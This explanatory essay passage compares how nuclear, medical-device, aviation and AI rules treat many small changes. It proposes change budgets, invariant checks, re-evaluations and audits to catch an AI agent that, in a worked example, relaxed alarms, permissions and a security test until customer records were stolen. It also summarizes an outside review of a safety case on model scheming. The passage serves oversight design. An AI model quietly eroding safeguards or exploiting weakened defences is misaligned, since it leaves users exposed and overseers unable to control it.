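Changes that operators may make without asking come under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, rather than the guide. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the regulation's current text, requires an operator to seek approval if a change meets any of eight criteria. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in how often accidents or malfunctions happen, or in how bad their consequences are. The other four cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the methods used in safety analyses.

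The operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report "as updated", which includes earlier changes made under the regulation even if the operator hasn't yet issued the next edition. The baseline therefore shifts with each change. The operator must keep a written evaluation of every change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Somebody could calculate a running total from these records, but the regulation doesn't require it.

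An older, stricter version required approval whenever the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". The NRC (1999) concluded that strict readings of this wording had burdened the industry "with no clear safety benefits". The commissioners wanted to allow minimal increases and, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper, specified that minimal meant greater than negligible. Enough increases of that size will eventually add up to a significant increase in risk.

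For radiation doses, the NRC put a number on "minimal". A change may use up to 10% of the remaining margin, which is the gap between the dose the operator currently calculates for an accident and the legal limit. If *M* is the original margin and an operator makes *n* changes of the largest permitted size, then

remaining margin = *M* × 0.9ⁿ.

Seven changes can leave 48% of the margin, and 22 can leave only 10%, without a single approval. The dose never reaches the limit, because each step is smaller than the last. For some accidents, a lower guideline dose stops the series much sooner. An advisory committee told the NRC in 1999 that the 10% allowed for each change "lacks sufficient justification", although the agency's staff and the industry accepted it.

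In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the regulation again. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use risk calculations to show that a change makes accidents or malfunctions only minimally more likely. In 1999 the agency had rejected the guide's risk thresholds for this purpose because the guide also covers accidents more severe than those a plant is designed for. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

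Using calculated risks would make it easier to keep a running total. But the proposal would also let operators with an acceptable program for checking their models change some methods of analysis without the review they need now. If a new method gives a lower risk for the same plant, the operator appears to gain margin even though the plant is no safer. To keep the total meaningful, the operator would have to recalculate the risk of earlier changes with the new method.

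### Medical devices, aircraft and the EU AI Act

Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The predicate may have qualified by the same route, so approvals can form a long chain. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The hip's maker had recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The chain shows how far a product can get from the evidence that supported the first device, though it does not prove that each device was slightly worse than its predecessor, as in bio-creep.

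The FDA is stricter about successive changes to a single device. Under its guidance, manufacturers should compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, rather than with their own latest version. Small changes therefore accumulate until they require a new submission. Once the FDA clears the modified device, that version becomes the new baseline.

For AI software, the FDA can also approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test them, and what effects they could have separately and together. It can then make those updates without a new submission. A later device that uses this one as its predicate must be compared with the version from before the planned changes, so those changes don't shift the baseline for later products. The plan's main weakness is that it can only cover combinations of changes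 that someone anticipated.

Aircraft makers often certify a new model as a changed version of an old one. Under the US rule on changed products, 14 CFR 21.101, the new version must generally meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies. The maker can keep older standards for parts that the change does not affect, for changes that are not significant, or where the newer standards would be impractical or add little safety. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all previous relevant design changes. But the rule sets no numerical limit on accumulated change, and Boeing could still certify the 737 MAX in 2017 as a version of an aircraft first approved in 1967.

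The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. The Act has no rule for adding up successive changes, so a series of small ones would trigger a new assessment only if somebody noticed that together they affected compliance or altered the intended purpose.

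An amendment postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to describe each change as small.

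| Rule | What a change is measured against | How earlier changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | The plant's current risk, plus a guideline for its total | Operators track them, and reviewers consider them |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The safety analysis report, including earlier changes | They become part of the reference |
| 510(k), new device | A predicate that the manufacturer chooses | They do not, if the predicate already has them |
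| 510(k), modified device | The version last cleared | Together, until the next clearance |
| Predetermined change control plan | The approved plan and the version before the changes | The plan assesses their combined effect in advance |
| 14 CFR 21.101 | Current safety standards and the certified type | The FAA considers them when it judges significance |
| EU AI Act | The original assessment and the Act's requirements | Only through their effect on compliance or purpose |

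None of these rules combines a fixed reference, a running total and a threshold that automatically triggers a full review. Software engineers could use all three more easily than reactor operators, because a computer can compare every current setting with an approved copy in seconds.

### A change budget for AI agents

The design below is a proposal that no published study appears to have tested on AI agents over months of work, although parts of it exist. Wu and colleagues gave a self-improving agent a lifetime budget for statistical mistakes, and Claude Code returns control to the user after a set number of blocked actions. Neither system counts approved changes that weaken a protection.

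The nearest established practice is Google's *error budget*, which Beyer, Jones and colleagues describe in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After that, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. This shows that engineers will accept an automatic stop. But the budget counts only failures that users have already experienced, and the customer-records service had no such failures before the theft.

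A *change budget* would count lost protections instead. The company saves an approved copy of the whole system, including its permissions, alarm thresholds and tests. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, compares the current system with that copy after every proposed change. When the difference passes a limit, the change has to wait for a full review. The table applies invented limits to the six changes in the customer-records service.

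| What the program counts | Limit | Total after all six changes |
|---|---|---|
| New permissions | 1 | 2 (the backup job and the partner's addresses) |
| Alarm thresholds, compared with the approved value | 2 times | 10 times |
| Tests that no longer block a release | 1 | 1 |
| Lines changed | 2,000 | Perhaps 20 |

The second change, raising the alarm threshold to 200 failed logins an hour, would have triggered a review because the limit was 40. Raising the threshold in four steps would also have triggered one, at the step from 35 to 60. The reviewer would probably have found nothing dangerous, approved the new threshold and restarted the counts. The backup job's wider access would then have used up the one new permission allowed, so the partner's request would have triggered another review before the delivery firm got in.

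That success is partly due to hindsight, since a limit of two new permissions would have let the partner's request through. The longer sessions and shorter log retention count only as lines changed, and they change very few. A line count helps find code that nobody has read closely, but it is a poor measure of risk, because a one-line change can remove a login check and a 2,000-line change may only rename variables. The company would need to add a category for time limits, and it would probably discover other missing categories only after an incident.

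The program should compare the current system with the approved copy, rather than add up every edit. If the agent raises an alarm threshold from 20 to 40 and later restores it, the difference returns to zero and the agent regains that part of its change budget. Adding up edits would count both changes against the budget and discourage the agent from undoing its mistakes. The log of edits is still needed, because an intruder could have used the weaker setting in between.

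### Units that cannot be added

A company could simplify the budget by giving each change points, perhaps five for a permission and two for a relaxed alarm, and holding a review when the total reaches 20. That would require a common scale for different kinds of lost margin, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found no such scale for reactors. Nuclear operators can partly address this with core damage frequency, but they need a detailed model of the plant to calculate it. The NRC warns that even with such a model, it can be difficult to account for effects that are hard to quantify or that arise from several changes together.

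Assigning points to each change separately would also have missed the main danger in the customer-records service, which came from the interaction between the backup job's access and the partner's access. Separate limits for permissions, alarms and tests avoid the false precision of a single score. They don't measure the interaction either, but they can prompt someone to look for it.

Keeping the categories separate also prevents improvements in one from offsetting new risks in another. With a single score, the agent could make up for opening the database to another company by adding three alarms. The NRC's ban on offsetting likely accidents with unlikely ones is a sensible precedent.

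### Splitting changes to stay under a limit

An NRC example from 1999 shows how much splitting a change can matter. The change would raise the calculated thyroid dose in a fuel handling accident from 25 to 65 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The legal limit is 300 rem, so the remaining margin is 275 rem and a minimal increase is at most 27.5 rem. The change adds 40 rem, so it needs approval.

The same increase could be made without approval as two changes of 20 rem. The first raises the dose from 25 to 45 rem, an increase within the 27.5 rem allowed. The remaining margin is then 255 rem, so the next change may add up to 25.5 rem, and the dose can rise to 65 rem. That is still below the guideline of 75 rem for this accident. An inspector might object if an operator deliberately split one project, but two unrelated projects a year apart would have the same effect without any bad faith.

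A change budget measured from a fixed reference limits the total change, however many steps it takes. The limit fails if the company gives each agent its own budget, because ten agents that may each add one permission could add ten to the same service. The budget therefore has to apply to the service as a whole and count changes made by people too.

Ignoring changes below a minimum size creates a similar problem. The NRC treated dose differences of about 0.1 rem as too small to review, which is reasonable for an uncertain calculation. But if increases of less than 5% in an alarm threshold didn't count toward a budget, and each was measured from the latest value, 48 increases of 4.9% would multiply the threshold by almost ten.

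### Budgets that reset too easily

Every budget needs a way to start again, but a careless reset can make the limit meaningless. This happened with Apple's early system for collecting data from users' computers, which added random noise to protect privacy and kept a *privacy budget*, a cap on how much the data could reveal about a person. Such budgets have a mathematical advantage over security settings, because the losses from separate reports can be added together. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that the system allowed a loss of up to 16 units a day and renewed the budget daily, so the permitted loss reached 480 units over 30 days and had no final limit.

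A reset after a real review is better, but it can still allow slow decline. If each review accepts a further loss of 5% of the current margin, eight reviews leave

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of the original. A company can guard against this with a second limit that no ordinary review resets, measured from the first approved version. In the alarm example, reviewers might approve a doubling from 20 to 40 and later another from 40 to 80, but a fixed ceiling of 100 would stop the next one. The NRC's guideline for a plant's total risk works in roughly this way. If the number of customers grows tenfold, the ceiling may really be too low, and the company should then justify a new one from the beginning instead of pointing to the values it has already accepted.

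### The cost of stopping

A budget delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes a day and one in 20 weakens something covered by the budget. With a limit of ten, a full review is due every ten working days. If each review takes one engineer three days, reviews take up 30% of that engineer's time. With a limit of two, the next review would be due before the last one had finished, and the company would either halt most of the agent's work or stop reviewing properly.

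Delay can also be dangerous. If an urgent security repair needs a temporary permission after the budget is used up, blocking the repair could leave a known vulnerability open. The company could let a named person approve an exception, provided that the permission expires and still counts toward the total. Too many exceptions would repeat the problem of the shuttle program's waivers, so the company should also limit how many it grants between full reviews.

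The NRC's experience suggests that a limit which stops too much harmless work will not last long. The agency relaxed the strict wording of 10 CFR 50.59 to allow "minimal" increases, and the 2026 proposal would give operators still more freedom. A company that wants its budget to last should count only changes that weaken a protection. It should also record how often reviews find a problem. If 20 reviews in a row find nothing, the limits may be too tight, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. The company could check whether they are still looking by planting a known fault before the next review.

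## Reviews of the whole system

A change budget triggers a full review but does not specify what the reviewers should examine. They can use several methods that assess only the system's present state, so the results do not depend on how many changes produced it. The fastest method takes milliseconds, and the slowest can take a team several months.

### Proving that a rule still holds

The customer-records service could have an invariant, such as "no outside account can read customer records", that a program checks after every change. Chen and colleagues protected code elements this way, and cloud companies apply the same idea to access rules. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains how Amazon Web Services (AWS) does it with a tool named Zelkova.

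An access policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula:

request succeeds = at least one "allow" statement covers it AND no "deny" statement covers it

The customer writes the invariant as a second policy that permits every acceptable request. Zelkova then searches for a request that the real policy allows and the second one refuses. It uses solvers, programs that reason about logical formulas, rather than testing sample requests. The solvers either find such a request or prove that none exists.

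In one example, a cloud folder holds an exam and its answers. The policy lets everyone read the folder, except that students may not read the answers. A test with a student's account gives the right result, but strangers on the internet can read the answers because they are not students. AWS similarly warns users of its policy language Cedar that sample questions such as "Can Alice view this document?" catch only obvious problems.

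Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a random sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. One AWS service reruns its checks whenever a customer changes a policy. Companies can therefore check an invariant after every change, although these figures don't measure how many breaches the checks prevented. The software company Stedi also uses the method. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system Stedi built to prove that its employees' accounts can never reach customers' data.

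A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under Zelkova's ready-made check for public access, a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. A company could let in one partner after another and stay below that number.

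The customer-records service has a harder problem. The reporting page's rules admit the partner, and the database's rules admit the backup account. Neither breaks the invariant by itself. The violation appears only when the checker follows the whole path:

partner can open the page → page uses the backup account → account can read every table

If the checker's model of the service lacks the middle step, it will prove that the records are safe when they are not. The service's security test sent real requests, so it worked even though nobody remembered the shortcut. A company would be safer running both kinds of check and preventing the agent from changing what happens when either one fails. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it cannot settle a question in time. If "unknown" counts as a pass, the check gives no protection on the hardest questions.

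### Would anyone approve this system today?

Another method is to review all the changes since the last approval as a single proposal. A program lists every difference between the approved copy and the current system, and someone who approved none of the changes decides whether to accept them together. This reviewer should see the list before reading the reasons for the changes, because each reason was persuasive enough to get a change approved.

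Zelkova can compare what today's access policy allows with what the original allowed. It reports whether today's policy is less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Incomparable means that each policy allows something the other refuses. If the result is "more permissive" or "incomparable", somebody has gained access that the original approval did not cover.

The reviewer also has to consider data drift, which a list of differences does not show. A good safety record is not enough reason to approve the system. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every software update to a self-driving car, and every change in its surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Similarly, three months without a theft are little evidence that a version of the service released yesterday is safe.

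The evidence for this method is indirect. A comparison of Boeing's two MCAS specifications would have shown that the software had become more powerful while its hazard rating stayed the same, and in Feng and colleagues' simulation a fixed reference stopped the slow decline. But a list of differences leaves out whatever stayed the same. In the customer-records service, it would show the backup job's wider access and the partner's new access, but not the programmer's shortcut that connects them, because it was already there when the company approved the system.

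### Testing everything again, and finding the cause

In a full re-evaluation, testers examine the whole running system on a fixed date as if it were new, including the parts that haven't changed. They might log in from a partner's network and try to fetch customer records, or guess passwords to see how long it takes someone to notice. If a danger arises at a random moment between quarterly reviews, it stays in place for about 45 days on average before the next review.

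Many of these tests can also run between the scheduled dates. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building tests from past incidents and failed stress tests. A company would run them before releasing a change to an agent's model, instructions, memory or tool rules, with stricter requirements for agents whose tools can do more damage. Such tests are good at preventing old failures from returning, but the customer-records service had no earlier theft to learn from, so its testers would have had to think of the attack themselves.

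When a re-evaluation fails, the team has to find out which changes are responsible. Undoing them one at a time can mislead the team, because reversing either the backup job's access or the partner's access closes the path, and whichever the team tries first looks like the only cause. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a search for combinations of changes that cause a failure. The search splits the changes into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half fails, the search continues within it. If both pass, the failure needs changes from both, so the search goes through each half while keeping the other half's changes applied.

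The table applies this to the six changes, numbered in the order the agent made them: sessions (1), alarm (2), backup job (3), security test (4), partner (5) and logs (6).

| Test | Changes in place | Can the partner read customer records? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | No | |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | No | The cause involves both halves |
| 3 | 1, with 4, 5, 6 | No | |
| 4 | 2, 3, with 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Search 2 and 3 |
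| 5 | 2, with 4, 5, 6 | No | |
| 6 | 3, with 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Change 3 is part of the cause |
| 7 | 4, with 1, 2, 3 | No | |
| 8 | 5, 6, with 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Search 5 and 6 |
| 9 | 5, with 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Change 5 is the other part |

Nine tests are enough for the search, although six changes have 64 possible combinations. If one change among 200 were responsible, the search would take at most 16 tests. In the worst case, where the failure occurs only when every change is present, the search takes fewer than two tests per change. Zeller's prototype found a single responsible change among 178,000 changed lines of a program within a few hours.

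The search needs a test that already shows the failure, so it can only explain a danger that is already known. Some combinations won't run, such as when one change relies on another that the search has removed. Zeller's extended version handles this by trying smaller groups, which takes roughly twice as many tests. An AI agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so each "test" in the table might require hundreds of runs. The search is also of little use when changes simply add up. If ten changes each use a tenth of the margin, it will correctly return all ten, but that doesn't help the team choose which to undo.

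### Safety cases and the assumptions behind them

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a "through-life document", which engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. They need measurements connected to its claims to know when the argument no longer holds.

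UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires *safety performance indicators*. Philip Koopman, the standard's primary author, and Aaron Kane gave a stricter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). An indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the team has to correct the argument or the system. Cornering smoothness is not normally an indicator, because passengers' comfort may have nothing to do with crashes. A threshold can also apply to a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within the limit, but several close together may exceed it.

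Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine, and that engineers can attach indicators to only some of the claims in a large safety case. They propose additional indicators that monitor the first set. One of these raises an alarm when an accident happens without warning from the first set, so it reveals a gap only after the harm has occurred.

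In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, recommends writing down each design assumption on which safety depends, along with how and when to check it and what to do if it fails. She would include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She would not rank assumptions by how likely they are to fail, because people estimate such odds badly.

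One of her examples is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was losing money, and someone had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool. The temperature alarm's threshold was then raised to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. Checking only that the temperature was below the alarm threshold would have missed the problem, but checking whether the chemical was still cold enough would have revealed it at once.

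The best evidence for the method comes from a drinking-water plant, where Dokas and two colleagues used an extension of Leveson's hazard analysis to look for warning signs. They found 43, of which the staff had been using only six. The plant's management and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced people have overlooked, but it doesn't show that the search prevents accidents. Collecting many measurements is no substitute for such a search. NASA's shuttle program was collecting 600 a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict it.

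For the customer-records service, a list in Leveson's format might begin like this:

| Assumption | Check | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen session stops working within an hour | Try to use an old session | After every change | Restore the limit |
| Staff learn of password guessing within 15 minutes | Send 100 wrong passwords an hour from a test address | Weekly | Lower the threshold or find a better alarm |
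| Logs go back further than most intruders stay hidden | Compare the oldest log with current figures on intrusions | Monthly | Keep logs for longer |
| Only the backup job uses the backup job's account | List every program that logs in with it | After every change | Give the other program its own account |

The last check would have failed before the agent made its first change, because the reporting page was already using the account. Leveson intends such checks to find assumptions that were wrong from the start as well as those that became wrong later. However, thinking of that check beforehand is much harder than writing it after reading about the theft.

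### Proposals for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. Proposals since then include a "continuous-evolution pattern" for systems that keep changing, from Lee, Zhu and colleagues' *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Under this pattern, the developer must argue after each update that the system "remains acceptably safe". The supporting evidence consists of a controlled update process, tests comparing the system with an earlier version or another system, indicators within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the new safety case.

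These tests could permit bio-creep if developers compare each update only with the last one, because the tests require "no statistically significant degradation" and a small test often misses a small loss. The indicators' limits protect better because they can serve as a fixed reference, as long as nobody relaxes them with each update. Lee and colleagues tried a different pattern in their case study of an AI system that helped a government evaluate bids, so they have not shown how this one works over a long series of updates.

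*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds the requirement that a system's description should record how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers. Its example is a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp, which vouches for the agent as configured but takes the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied. A change by the supplier could therefore undermine RobotCorp's argument even if RobotCorp changed nothing.

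### Outside audits and reports without blame

People who wrote a safety case, or approved the changes since, have reasons to believe it still holds. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested what outsiders could add. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. They looked for ways the model could cause harm, checked the logic of each step and wrote three arguments against the conclusion.

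The reviewers found that the safety case did not make clear whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, so a reader could not tell which later changes would affect the argument. It also did not specify what behaviour would invalidate it, although the developer was working to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked. The reviewers' list of possible routes to harm included a gradual one, in which staff rely on AI too much, the company's defences weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness.

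The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, partly to counter the developer's bias, and they judged the value of their own work. Most of their criticisms are about missing information, which DeepMind may have had but not published. Even so, an internal team could easily stop noticing these gaps.

The whole review took about four person-months. A company that wanted the same review for each monthly release would need four full-time reviewers. If each review still lasted three months, the results for January's version would arrive in April. Outside audits on this scale suit major releases and yearly checks but not an agent's daily edits.

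Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found most of the problems that later led directly to it, including leaking valves and faulty pressure gauges. According to Leveson, Union Carbide never followed up to make sure the plant had fixed them.

Incident reports can reach a company sooner than the next audit. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish the people who report, and it removes their names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

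Such a reporting system could have helped the engineer in the customer-records service. When the security test failed on the day the partner gained access, reporting the failure would have drawn attention to the engineer's decision to let releases go ahead despite failures. Barrett and colleagues recommend a no-blame culture for safety cases too, with the organization rather than an individual as the author. But reports cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to pass on. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, credits a whole-system approach with large falls in accident rates in aviation and other industries. Aviation changed in many ways over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

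### Which method would have objected, and when

Suppose the company had used all of these methods during the three months when the agent relaxed the service's settings for sessions, alarms, access and logging.

| Method | First objection | When it would reveal the path to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant on customer records, checked after every change | Change 5, the partner's access | Before change 5 takes effect, if the check covers the shortcut |
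| Weekly comparison with the approved system | Within a week of change 1, the longer sessions | Only if the reviewer asks what else uses the backup account |
| Quarterly full re-evaluation | At the end of the quarter | The same day, which could be after the theft |
| Checks of the listed assumptions | Change 1, or earlier because of the shared account | As soon as someone lists the programs that use the account |
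| No-blame incident reports | The day the security test fails | Within days, if somebody investigates the failure |
| Yearly outside audit | Up to a year later | During the audit, if the auditors test the reporting page |

The invariant would still hold after the longer sessions, the higher alarm threshold and the shorter log retention, because none of them lets an outsider read a record. The weekly comparison would show all three changes but could easily miss the open path. The two checks therefore complement each other, and both take little effort to run once somebody has written the invariant and saved an approved copy. The re-evaluation takes more work, but it is the best chance of finding a danger that nobody thought to list.

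### Reviewers can drift too

A serious objection to whole-system reviews is that reviewers face the same pressures as everyone else. After ten audits that find nothing, the eleventh may be a formality. If the system keeps failing a requirement, people may rewrite the requirement so that the system passes.

Leveson's analysis of NASA after the *Columbia* accident lends the objection some support. NASA created an independent authority to approve technical standards and exceptions. Leveson wrote that it could fail if outside pressure weakened the standards, waivers became routine, or reviews took so long that engineers found ways around them. In her account, routine waivers and slow reviews had already contributed to the loss of *Columbia*, and the pressures behind them remained after flights resumed.

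Rotating reviewers helps because a new reviewer has not spent years getting used to the system's faults. US law applies this idea to financial audits, where the partner in charge of a public company's audit must step down after five years. But a new reviewer also lacks the previous one's knowledge of the system. A reviewer who had worked on the customer-records service for years might have remembered the shortcut, so the outgoing reviewer should leave a written list of such oddities.

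Independent reviewers face less pressure to approve. Leveson suggests that the people who monitor and act on indicators may need to belong to a separate organization from managers with deadlines to meet. But independent reviewers can also have less access to information. DeepMind's outside reviewers were free to criticize, but they worked mainly from published documents. A company can share confidential material with reviewers it trusts. It can also monitor the review process itself. Leveson proposes tracking how long approvals take, since a steady increase is an early sign that engineers may start to avoid seeking approval.

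Even with both measures, a company can change what the reviewers check, so it also needs to record every change to the standard, including changes to the invariants, the indicators' thresholds and the list of assumptions. Each entry should give the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, who asked for it, and whether the system was breaking the old rule at the time. Anthropic's public change log and list of past failures similarly let outsiders see that some rules became looser after the company had failed to meet them.

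A company's record of its standard could also drift, but people can supervise it far more easily than the system. An agent may change a service 20 times a day, while a company might change its standard a dozen times a year. One person could read all of a year's entries in an afternoon, starting with the first version.
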